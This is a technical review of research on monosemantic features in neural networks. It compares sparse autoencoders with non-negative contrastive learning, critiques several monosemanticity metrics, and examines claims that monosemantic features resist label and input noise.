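Bricken and colleagues turned to SAEs after the sparse language models they trained still had polysemantic neurons. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents, 460 of which they set aside as dead or almost never active.

One of the remaining latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues also found a matching latent when they repeated the procedure on a second model.

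They chose that latent because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically, so it can't be treated as representative of the others. For a fairer sample, one member of the team rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from all levels of activation, not just the strongest, and scored 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he couldn't form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues regard a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The gap is very large, but it comes from one rater and a tiny model.

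Latents also did better than neurons in an automated test. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether the latent or neuron makes particular tokens more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Gao and colleagues worked with much larger models, but ran many of their quality tests on GPT-2 small. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language, and found the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. These latents did substantially better than the best of the layer's own dimensions. Some of this advantage may come simply from having more candidates, since an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, while a layer of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions.

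Their other comparison doesn't have this problem. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how widely the change spread over the model's predictions for the following tokens. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the possible predictions, while removing one of the layer's own dimensions affected 60%. A random direction would give about 64%, so by this measure the layer's dimensions are hardly more meaningful than random directions.

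Gao and colleagues also caution that an explanation can score well even when it is too broad. In one case from earlier work, a feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still got a high score because the test hardly penalized excess breadth. Although they were able to train SAEs at large scale, they say that a large share of the latents' randomly sampled activations, especially on GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

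### Evidence from image models and labelled concepts

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They proposed the MonoSemanticity score, which doesn't require class labels. A separate image network, DINOv2, estimates how similar each pair of images is. The score for a latent is the average similarity over all pairs, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly. A latent that responds only to koalas gets a high score because photographs of koalas resemble one another.

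In each of the five places examined in CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best latent of an SAE of the same width scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the place and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many latents, the best one always scored 1.00. These are maximums, and a very wide SAE is likely to have at least one latent that responds only to a few nearly identical images, so the comparison across all latents is more informative. At equal width, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original neurons, so the improvement doesn't depend on extra dimensions. Overall, scores rose as the SAE widened to four times the original width, then fell, although the number of high-scoring latents kept growing.

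The neurons' score of 0.01 is suspiciously low. Pach and colleagues rescale each neuron's values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An ordinary neuron takes positive and negative values, so most images probably fall in the middle and keep a moderate weight. The score is then close to the average similarity of random images, whatever the neuron responds to most strongly. The ordinary network's semantic consistency of 1.0% has much the same weakness.

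Pach and colleagues also tested whether the score matches human judgement. They showed participants two sets of 16 images, each containing the images that most strongly activate one neuron, and asked which set's images were more alike. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each answered three times. The majority answer matched the score on 79.0% of questions. Agreement was 55.7%, hardly better than chance, when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Participants saw only the images with the strongest activations, so the study did not test whether people would find images that activate a neuron more weakly equally coherent.

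Sparser codes scored better for monosemanticity but reconstructed the input less accurately. The SAE explained 31.3% of the variation in CLIP's vectors with one active latent per image and 74.9% with 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20, which explained 66.8%.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used labelled text instead. In one test, they compared the language model Gemma-2-2B with two SAEs that had about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each concept in a dataset, they listed the 80 dimensions with the highest average activation, then measured how much the lists overlapped. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the model and 18% in the smaller SAE. So even among the SAE's most active latents, many were not specific to one part of speech.

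They argue that overlap is too crude, because a neuron may activate for two concepts but at clearly different strengths. Their concept separability score compares the full distributions of a neuron's values. For k concepts with distributions f₁ to fₖ, it is

√( [H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] ÷ log₂ k )

Here M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the neuron has the same distribution for every concept, because M is then no more spread out than the individual distributions, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all.

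The score, averaged over all neurons or latents, rose on all five datasets. The smallest gain was on emotions, from 0.32 in the model to 0.43 in the smaller SAE and 0.45 in the larger one. The largest was on news topics, from 0.37 to 0.65 and 0.71. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any neuron or latent whose activations all belong to one concept. A latent that activates for just one news article automatically scores 1, and SAEs have many rarely active latents.

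### What the measures count

These studies all find that latents are more monosemantic than neurons, but they measure monosemanticity differently. For example, the striped-fur latent described earlier is readable but has low semantic consistency. A human rater would probably recognise the stripes and give it a high score. Its MonoSemanticity score would depend on whether DINOv2 places a zebra near a tabby cat. Its separability score would be lower because its values would be similar for tigers, zebras and tabby cats. But a latent that responded weakly to sport and strongly to business would get a high separability score, even though it responds to two concepts.

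Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, say there is still no consensus on how to define or measure the monosemanticity of latents. They show that the MonoSemanticity score depends heavily on which network is used to measure similarity. Two random images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP's vector space and 0.07 in DINOv3's, where 1 means identical directions, so using CLIP makes all latents look more monosemantic. This should affect the results from Pach and colleagues less, since they used DINOv2, which comes from the same family as DINOv3.

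Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs neither labels nor a second network. They describe each image by the set of latents it activates more than usual. For two images, they divide the number of latents in both sets by the number in at least one. If two images share six latents out of ten in total, the ratio is 0.6. A latent's score is the average of this ratio over pairs of images that activate it.

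They then tested whether SAEs with higher average scores allow cleaner removal of a concept. They trained a classifier on each SAE's code, deleted the latents it relied on most for a class, and measured how far accuracy on that class dropped. Among SAEs trained on CLIP, the correlation between this drop and the new score was 0.86 when they deleted four latents, compared with 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score. Among SAEs trained on DINOv3, the two correlations were similar, at 0.88 and 0.89. The new score seems to help mainly when the judging network is poor.

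This measure still favors concepts that coincide with whole categories of image, even though it doesn't use labels. Filus and Pokuciński expect a latent for bird wings to score higher because it occurs together with latents for beaks and feathers. A latent for grass would occur with cows in one image and footballers in another, so it would score low even if it responded only to grass. Filus and Pokuciński also compare SAEs only with one another, so the evidence that latents are more monosemantic than neurons still comes from the other measures.

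### Opposed concepts

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK codes in practice contain no negative values. Zhu and colleagues object that many concepts have two opposite sides, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, which a network can represent along one direction with opposite signs. A non-negative code needs a separate latent for each side, or it loses one side. Using two latents doesn't make the code less sparse, since only one is active at a time, but it uses an extra latent and hides that the two are opposite sides of one concept.

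Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the K scores furthest from zero and preserves their signs. In one of their examples, a single latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, and AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity.

They also tested steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. They aimed to make models safer on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, without lowering their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with a TopK SAE raised the safety score from 17.0 to 78.2 and lowered the MMLU score from 77.3 to 75.2. With AbsTopK, the safety score was 81.3 and the MMLU score was 75.9. These gains over TopK are modest, and in three of the four layers tested, a simpler method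 that uses labelled examples was slightly better on safety.

It is less clear whether signed latents are more *monosemantic*. A signed latent can also combine two unrelated concepts that rarely occur together, as the toy dimension h = x₁ − x₂ did, and the reconstruction loss would favor this because it uses one latent instead of two. In the example with three directions, a + b equals −c. AbsTopK with K = 1 would keep the score of −1 for c and reconstruct the input perfectly, whereas the non-negative code got the size wrong. But if the network was representing the concepts a and b together, the signed code would include neither of them.

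The objection applies equally to NCL. Its output dimensions can't be negative either, so it would also need two of them for a pair of opposites.

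## Which strategy gives features that hold up better under noise, and why?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether monosemantic features, besides being easier to interpret, also help a classifier cope with flawed data, such as wrong labels or grainy photographs. Features from both strategies held up better than ordinary ones, and NCL's usually held up best. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to monosemanticity, but their experiment doesn't separate it from other differences between the features, and their supporting theory has a serious flaw.

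### The set-up

Zhang and colleagues compared the features of the ordinary network, the NCL network, and the SAE trained on the frozen ordinary network. They pretrained each network for 200 epochs (passes through the photographs) and took 2,048 features per photograph from it. The SAE also had 2,048 latents and used TopK to keep 256 active for each photograph. They trained each linear classifier for 50 epochs.

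To test label noise, they replaced some of the classifier's training labels with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on correctly labelled photographs. In the other tests, they trained the classifier on clean data and measured its accuracy on altered photographs.

### How a classifier can learn from 90% wrong labels

Even at the highest noise rate in the experiment, 90%, the right label is still the most common one for each class. Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs of boathouses. About 100 keep the right label, and the other 900 get wrong labels spread evenly over 99 classes, so each wrong label appears on only about nine photographs. The right label is eleven times as common as any other, and it would stay the most common until the noise rate reached 99%. With only two classes, the wrong label would become more common once the noise rate passed 50%.

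The noise doesn't change which classifier is best, either. If a classifier picks the true class for a share *a* of the photographs, then it matches the noisy label for

0.1*a* + 0.009(1 − *a*)

of them. This rises with *a*, so the classifier that best predicts the noisy labels is also the best at predicting the true ones. With unlimited data, a training method that found this classifier would lose nothing to the noise.

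Wrong labels do harm because the training data is limited. A linear classifier with 2,048 features and 100 classes has more than 200,000 weights, and it overfits when training adjusts them to fit chance patterns in the wrong labels as well as the real pattern in the right ones. The label-noise tests therefore measure how much a classifier overfits on each set of features.

### Accuracy with wrong labels

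Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset and features | 0% wrong | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 66.8 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |
| ImageNet-100, SAE | 66.1 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet-100, NCL | 66.8 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 54.6 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100, SAE | 54.5 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
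| CIFAR-100, NCL | 52.8 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 45.0 |

At 90% noise on ImageNet-100, the SAE achieved more than four fifths of NCL's gain without changing the network, but on CIFAR-100 it achieved only about a quarter.

The gains are much smaller at the noise rates most datasets are likely to have. With 2% of ImageNet-100 labels wrong, accuracy was 65.4% for the ordinary features, 65.9% for the SAE and 66.2% for NCL.

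The SAE sometimes beats NCL. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.7 points ahead with clean labels and slightly ahead at 30% noise, although the lead at 30% was within the margin of error. In the 2024 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, which covers noise rates in ten-point steps, the SAE is also ahead at 70% noise, by 49.7% to 49.5%.

The published figures have error margins of 0.1 to 0.4 points, but these probably understate how much the results vary. For the SAE on CIFAR-100 at 90% noise, the preprint gives 39.1%, whereas the published version gives 38.0% with a margin of 0.1. NCL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 oddly rises by 1.4 points when a tenth of the labels are made wrong. In the preprint, the SAE's lead over the ordinary features on ImageNet-100 falls from 2.2 points at 10% noise to 0.5 at 20%, then climbs to 3.3 at 50%. The margins may be too small because the repeated runs retrained only the classifier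 and not the network, though the paper doesn't specify this. Differences of about a point are therefore weak evidence, but the gains of ten points or more at 90% noise are much too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

Zhang and colleagues also tested symmetric cross-entropy, a well-known training loss meant to protect the classifier itself from wrong labels. With 95% of the labels wrong, this loss and the monosemantic features each improved accuracy, and using both improved it further. So the features seem to provide a benefit that the loss doesn't.

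### Accuracy on altered photographs

To test input noise, Zhang and colleagues added random values to the test photographs. With strong noise drawn from a bell curve (a standard deviation of 0.6), accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from about 67% to 28.9% for the ordinary features, 30.7% for the SAE and 33.3% for NCL. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the SAE's lead over the ordinary features was only 0.2 points, while NCL's was 2.6. Noise drawn evenly from a fixed range did less damage. At its highest strength, accuracy was 60.7% for the ordinary features, 61.1% for the SAE and 61.9% for NCL.

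NCL's larger advantage here makes sense because the SAE receives its input from an unchanged network. If noise in a photograph has already distorted that network's output, the SAE can at best filter out some of the distortion. NCL trains the network itself differently, which may make it less sensitive to the noise. Wrong labels don't alter the photographs or the network's outputs and affect only the classifier, which may explain why the SAE does relatively better there.

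Both methods also helped on three harder versions of ImageNet-100: sketches of the objects, photographs redrawn in the style of paintings, and photographs with corruptions such as blur. But a comparison with earlier results makes these gains look less useful. Zhang and colleagues took their features from the projector, which developers normally discard. Wang and colleagues had tested features from the backbone on the same kinds of image:

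| Features | Sketches | Painting styles | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, projector | 23.5 | 16.5 | 31.7 |
| SAE on ordinary projector output | 24.4 | 17.2 | 32.5 |
| NCL, projector | 25.2 | 18.7 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary, backbone | 27.1 | 19.6 | 34.5 |
| NCL, backbone | 28.0 | 21.2 | 36.1 |

On all three, the ordinary backbone beat NCL's projector output, which contains the monosemantic features. The two groups of results come from separate training runs, so small differences between them mean little. Still, using the backbone would help a classifier handle unfamiliar images more than making the projector's features monosemantic would. The backbone of an NCL network had the best results in the table, but the constraint does not apply to that layer directly, so the gain isn't clear evidence that monosemantic features help.

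### The choice of layer

Under label noise, the projector's outputs are better features than the backbone's. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the backbones' outputs. With clean labels, these classifiers did better than those trained on the projector's outputs, reaching 68.6% accuracy for the ordinary network and 69.5% for NCL. At 30% noise, their accuracy fell to 49.3% and 50.6%, about ten points below that of the projector-based classifiers. At 90% noise, it fell to 9.7% and 9.8%.

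Zhang and colleagues point out that NCL's gain under noise disappears at the backbone, and that this is what one would expect if monosemanticity causes the gain, since NCL only constrains the projector's output. (One figure in this comparison conflicts with their main results. It gives NCL's projector output 50.5% at 60% noise instead of 60.8%, probably because of a misprint.)

The same results also suggest that something other than monosemanticity protects against noise. At 90% noise, accuracy in this comparison was 34.4% with the ordinary network's projector output and 9.7% with its backbone features. Monosemanticity can't explain this gap of almost 25 points, because the ordinary projector's features already have the lowest possible semantic consistency, and the backbone's features can't be less monosemantic by this measure. Some other property of the projector's output must protect the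 classifier, and its effect is nearly twice as large as NCL's gain over ordinary features. NCL and the SAE may simply strengthen that property.

Zhang and colleagues report 66.8% accuracy on clean labels for both NCL and the ordinary network. In their feature-selection experiment, Wang and colleagues reported the same figure for the ordinary network but 68.9% for NCL. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier results to the choice of layer, because Wang and colleagues mostly tested the backbone. That doesn't explain this gap, because the feature-selection experiment also used projector outputs, apparently in the same set-up. If the earlier figure is right, the later experiment underestimates NCL's accuracy on clean labels and possibly on noisy ones as well.

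### An SAE without extra width

Unlike a typical SAE, the one in the experiment had no more latents than its input had dimensions. If the network's output represented more than 2,048 concepts, the SAE had too few latents to separate them all. It still raised semantic consistency on both datasets, but by less than NCL did.

It's hard to predict how a wider SAE would do. It might produce more monosemantic latents, but each extra latent would give the classifier another hundred weights to fit wrong labels. The experiment compares NCL with only one SAE of modest width, so its ranking may not apply to the two strategies in general.

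Zhang and colleagues did vary the number of active latents. Accuracies on ImageNet-100, in per cent, were:

| Active latents | 0% wrong | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 45.9 |
| 128 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| 512 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
| 1,024 | 66.8 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| No SAE | 66.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 34.5 |

Sparser codes lowered accuracy somewhat on clean labels and raised it a lot at 90% noise, though going below 256 active latents brought almost no further gain. At 30% noise, using the SAE with 64 or 128 active latents was worse than using no SAE. Using 256 is a good compromise on this dataset, but finding that out requires trying several values.

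### Does monosemanticity cause the gain?

The scores for the two methods on the two datasets fit Zhang and colleagues' preferred explanation. The SAE on CIFAR-100 had the lowest semantic consistency, 3.1, and the smallest gain at 90% noise, 2.6 points. NCL on ImageNet-100 had the highest consistency, 12.3, and the largest gain, 13.6 points. The other two cases lie in between, with consistencies of 7.2 and 8.2 and gains of 11.2 and 9.6 points.

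Using a classifier trained with 90% wrong labels, Zhang and colleagues also calculated the semantic consistency of the dimension with the highest value for each photograph. On ImageNet-100, it averaged 22.5 for photographs the classifier got right and 14.9 for those it got wrong. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 16.3 and 9.4. The ordinary network's dimensions average 1.0 on the measure used elsewhere in the paper, which is too low if some of them score 15 or 22. So either the network here was NCL's, or the calculation was different.

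This evidence is also partly circular. Semantic consistency depends on the dataset's class labels, which are also what the classifier predicts. The grass dimension described earlier scores low, and it would do little to help a classifier tell cows from horses. So the correlation shows that dimensions that match the classes help to predict them. A typical photograph of a boathouse is also likely both to activate a boathouse dimension strongly and to be easy to classify, even if neither causes the other.

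Rotation gives a more basic reason to doubt that monosemanticity is the cause. If all of NCL's vectors are rotated together, like the cat and the car in the earlier example, the features are no longer monosemantic, but the vectors' inner products stay the same. A linear classifier trained by ordinary gradient descent, with weights starting at zero, would be equally accurate on the rotated vectors at every noise rate. Gradient descent changes a class's weights by adding multiples of the training photographs' vectors, so the weights are always a sum of such multiples. The score a new photograph gets for that class therefore depends only on inner products between the photographs' vectors, which rotation doesn't change.

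The argument doesn't cover every training method. Small random starting weights should make little difference, but some popular methods, such as Adam, adapt the step size for each weight separately and so treat particular axes differently. The paper doesn't name the method used to train its classifiers. If the argument covers that method, then whatever protected NCL's classifier would also have protected a classifier on polysemantic features with the same inner products.

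A more plausible cause is that NCL pushes the inner products of dissimilar photographs towards zero. The classifier's score for a new photograph amounts to a weighted vote by the training photographs, in which those with the most similar vectors count most. With NCL, a new boathouse therefore gets its votes mainly from other boathouses, among which the right label is eleven times as common as any other. In an ordinary network, photographs of many other things may have small positive or negative inner products with the boathouse, and their wrong labels add noise to the vote. TopK may help in the same way by removing the small values that unrelated photographs share. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues mean when they say that monosemantic features are better separated. But rotating the features removes monosemanticity without changing their separation, so the two are different properties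 even if the same training often produces both.

Sparsity is another possible explanation. Each SAE code has 1,792 zeros among its 2,048 entries, and NCL's vectors are also mostly zeros, unlike ordinary ones. Testing whether sparsity alone is enough would require features that are sparse but still polysemantic. These could come from keeping the 256 largest entries of each ordinary vector and setting the rest to zero, or from an SAE with a random, untrained encoder. The results for different numbers of active latents don't show whether sparsity alone is enough, because having fewer active latents probably makes the latents both sparser and more monosemantic, and Zhang and colleagues don't report semantic consistency for each setting. The sparsity penalty that Wang and colleagues tried doesn't show this either, because it produced hardly any zeros.

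The classifier's training might also account for some of the gain. A classifier overfits less if its training stops earlier or uses a stronger penalty on large weights. Smaller feature values have a similar effect, because the weights then need more training to grow large enough to fit wrong labels. NCL and the SAE can produce feature values of a different size from the ordinary network's, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe tuning the classifier separately for each set of features.

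Ordinary features probably contain enough information for a much better result at 90% noise. A simple classifier could average the vectors of all photographs with a given label, then assign each new photograph to the nearest average. Among photographs labelled "boathouse", a tenth really are boathouses and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes, so their average lies about 9% of the way from the centre of the whole dataset to the centre of the real boathouses. Every label's average shifts towards its own class in the same way, and with enough photographs the random error in these averages becomes small. If this classifier did well on ordinary features, monosemantic features would mostly help by reducing the harm from a badly suited training method.

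### The two-concept theory

Zhang and colleagues support their explanation with two theorems about a very small model with two concepts, x₁ and x₂. Each concept is absent (zero) with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂, and 0 if not. A network with a single dimension can store either x₁ alone, which is monosemantic, or x₁ − x₂, which is polysemantic. The toy models of superposition produce the same polysemantic arrangement.

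To compare the two features, they use a measure of how well a feature separates the classes:

J = (difference between the class means) ÷ (σ₀σ₁)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the feature's standard deviations within the two classes. With clean labels, J is 6.20 for x₁ and 10.16 for x₁ − x₂, so the polysemantic feature is better. According to the theorems, label noise reduces J proportionally more for x₁ − x₂, and x₁ has the higher J when at least 25% of the labels are wrong.

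J is flawed because it depends on the units. Doubling a feature halves its J without changing how well the feature separates the classes. The difference between its means doubles, but so do both standard deviations, so their product quadruples. The feature x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of x₁. Halving it to give both features the same range would double its J and put it ahead of x₁ at every noise rate below 50%.

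A measure without this problem, d, divides the difference between the means by the square root of the average variance. Doubling the feature doesn't change d, because the numerator and denominator both double. The following table compares the two measures. The paper gives only the two clean values of J; the other figures are calculated here from its assumptions.

| | x₁ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| J, clean labels | 6.20 | 10.16 |
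| J, 25% wrong | 2.10 | 2.09 |
| J, 40% wrong | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| d, clean labels | 1.58 | 2.76 |
| d, 25% wrong | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| d, 40% wrong | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The calculation confirms that J crosses over at about 25%, even though the paper's formula for the noisy variances mistakenly has 1 + S² instead of 1 − S², where S is the probability that a concept is absent. But the polysemantic feature remains better on the measure that doesn't depend on units.

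The polysemantic feature also stays ahead in accuracy, which is what the experiment measured. The label depends only on whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, so a threshold at zero classifies every input correctly. With x₁ alone, the best rule, choosing label 1 when x₁ is above 0.375, is right only 77% of the time. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, these thresholds also predict the noisy labels best, so with enough data the accuracies on the true labels stay at 100% and 77%.

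Part of the theorems' claim does survive the change of measure. With 40% of the labels wrong, x₁ keeps 16% of its original d and x₁ − x₂ keeps only 12%, so the polysemantic feature still loses proportionally more. But this has nothing to do with its being polysemantic. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that a share η of the labels is wrong. Mixing the classes shrinks the difference between the means by a factor of 1 − 2η. It also adds η(1 − η) times the square of the original difference to the average variance. The new value of d is therefore

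d′ = (1 − 2η) d ÷ √(1 + η(1 − η) d²)

Noise removes a larger share of d from features that separate the clean classes well, whether or not they are monosemantic. But d′ always increases with d, so the feature with the larger d still has the larger d′ under noise.

Input noise does put polysemantic features at a disadvantage in this model. If each concept's value has independent random error, x₁ picks up the error of one concept and x₁ − x₂ picks up the errors of both, which doubles the added variance. Zhang and colleagues show that x₁ has the higher J once the error's standard deviation reaches 0.55. But J is misleading here too, because at 0.55, d is 0.67 for x₁ and 0.91 for x₁ − x₂. However large the error grows, d stays about 30% higher for x₁ − x₂, because the second concept adds more information than noise.

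The model's noise rates also don't correspond to those in the experiment. When 90% of labels over 100 classes are wrong, photographs of boathouses and jeans that carry one of those two labels have the right one eleven times as often as the wrong one. This is equivalent to a noise rate of about 8% with two classes, and at that rate even J is higher for the polysemantic feature. The main effect of 90% noise on this pair is that only about 11% of its photographs have either label. A theory of the experiment would therefore have to explain what happens when useful labels are scarce. The theorems can't explain this because they assume exact knowledge of the means and variances.

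### The simulation with forty concepts

Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger version of the model, with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions. The label is whichever concept has the largest value. The monosemantic features keep 20 concepts and drop the other 20, while the polysemantic ones mix all 40. A linear classifier on each gave these accuracies:

| | Monosemantic | Polysemantic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 50% | 58% |
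| 90% wrong labels | 31% | 26% |
| Noisy inputs | 19% | 16% |

With clean data, the monosemantic features do about as well as they can, because they keep 20 concepts and the largest concept is among them only half of the time. The polysemantic features do better because they contain some information about every concept. With noisy data, the monosemantic features do better, as they did in the experiment with photographs. This simulation is better evidence than the theorems because it measures accuracy directly.

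The simulation doesn't represent superposition very realistically, though. Each concept is present in four out of five inputs, whereas superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues appeared when concepts were rare. The simulation also leaves out the ReLU that those models use to filter out interference between concepts. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how training with the same objective produced both kinds of feature.

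The result with wrong labels probably comes from overfitting. Each example has 39 possible wrong labels, so the right one is still more than four times as common as any other, and the most accurate classifier on the noisy labels is again the most accurate on the true ones. With enough training examples, the polysemantic features should regain their eight-point lead. Repeating the simulation with more and more examples would test this and take little compute. Rerunning it with rotated copies of the monosemantic features would test whether their advantage depends on monosemanticity.

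## Does the pretraining strategy work for language models and other large models?

The evidence for NCL comes from small image networks. Language models are a harder test because they probably store far more concepts, and because even a small drop in performance matters when a training run costs millions of dollars. Researchers have trained some language models with neurons that are easier to interpret and others with much simpler connections, but nobody has trained one whose neurons are all monosemantic. The best result at scale comes from a model trained on images and captions.

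### Softmax linear units

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feedforward layers process each token's vector separately, by passing it through a set of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make these neurons monosemantic by replacing their activation function with

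SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The sum runs over all the neurons in the layer, so strong values suppress weak ones. With four neurons, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), comes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread over all four, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors representing each concept with one neuron.

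The neurons became much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalisation step after the SoLU to shift and rescale each vector to a standard average and spread. With this step, models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Some of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in the baseline models to about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They rated 60 neurons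 per model, so the gain in the largest model was about five neurons and could be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU models, so SoLU may account for only part of the gain.

The normalisation also brought back some of what SoLU had suppressed. For example, one concept might activate a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), while a weaker one is spread over two, (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the first is about seven times as long as the second. Normalisation then makes them equally long. A researcher looking at the SoLU outputs would clearly see the first concept's neuron but might miss the second concept, even though the next layer receives both at the same strength.

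Elhage and colleagues found signs that this was happening. For a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right", one of them sorted about a thousand examples, informally and not blind, by whether they fitted that description. Far more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. They concluded that SoLU probably made some features easier to read while hiding others. They also took the results as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when SoLU discouraged it and recovered when the normalisation allowed it again.

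They later lost confidence in their measure too. Looking at a neuron's strongest activations shows only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. A method that rewards large, clean activations can therefore improve the score without making the neuron monosemantic overall.

### Why sparse activations were not enough

Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the extreme case of activation sparsity. This rules out superposition, because a concept can no longer be represented by a mixture of several neurons, but many neurons were still polysemantic.

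They blame the training loss. Language models minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that four concepts, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and that each is always followed by its own token. Suppose also that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though there is no superposition.

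In this example, the neuron lowers the loss by the amount of information in its on/off signal, which is greatest when it is on half the time. A neuron reserved for a concept that appears in one in a thousand inputs is almost always off and provides very little information. The model's loss is lower if the same neuron also responds to many other rare concepts.

Squared error doesn't create this incentive here, because the squared errors in the four predicted probabilities sum to 0.5 on average for both versions of the neuron. SAEs minimise a squared error, so Bricken and colleagues expect them to avoid the problem. The guarantee for NCL also relies on a squared loss.

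Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot produce fully monosemantic language models. The example doesn't quite establish this, because it depends on a shortage of neurons. With one neuron per concept, the model could represent all four separately and reduce its loss to zero. Language models of ordinary width probably do have too few neurons to give every useful concept its own, but a much wider layer should weaken the incentive for polysemantic neurons. The argument also doesn't rule out partial improvements like SoLU's.

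### Non-negative language models and mixtures of experts

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of a vector for the preceding text and a vector for the token. Rotating all of these vectors together leaves the scores unchanged, so the final layer has the same ambiguity as ordinary contrastive learning. A non-negativity constraint can reduce that ambiguity. Li, Liu and colleagues imposed such constraints during pretraining in *Semi-Nonnegative GPT*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper. Qi Zhang, a co-author, had also worked on NCL.

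Li and colleagues report that the resulting features are very sparse, close to orthogonal and useful for other tasks, and claim a theoretical guarantee that the features are monosemantic. Sparsity and orthogonality alone are weak evidence of monosemanticity. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes the vectors from different neurons as sparse and orthogonal as possible.

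Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, focused on the width of the feedforward layers. They trained small language models on chess games written as text, because the board state provides a list of concepts to look for. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that detected it best, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. Adding neurons to the feedforward layers raised the average more efficiently than enlarging the whole model. Sparser activations usually helped too, although the sparsest models were not always the best.

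They also compared a wide model with a narrower one plus an SAE, at a similar total number of parameters. The wide model, with 8,192 neurons in the layer, scored 0.53. The narrower model, with 2,048 neurons and an SAE with 4,096 latents, scored 0.45. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two strategies in a language model, but it favours the wide model because the score counts only the best detector for each property, and the wide model had twice as many candidates. A high score also does not mean that the best detectors respond only to that property.

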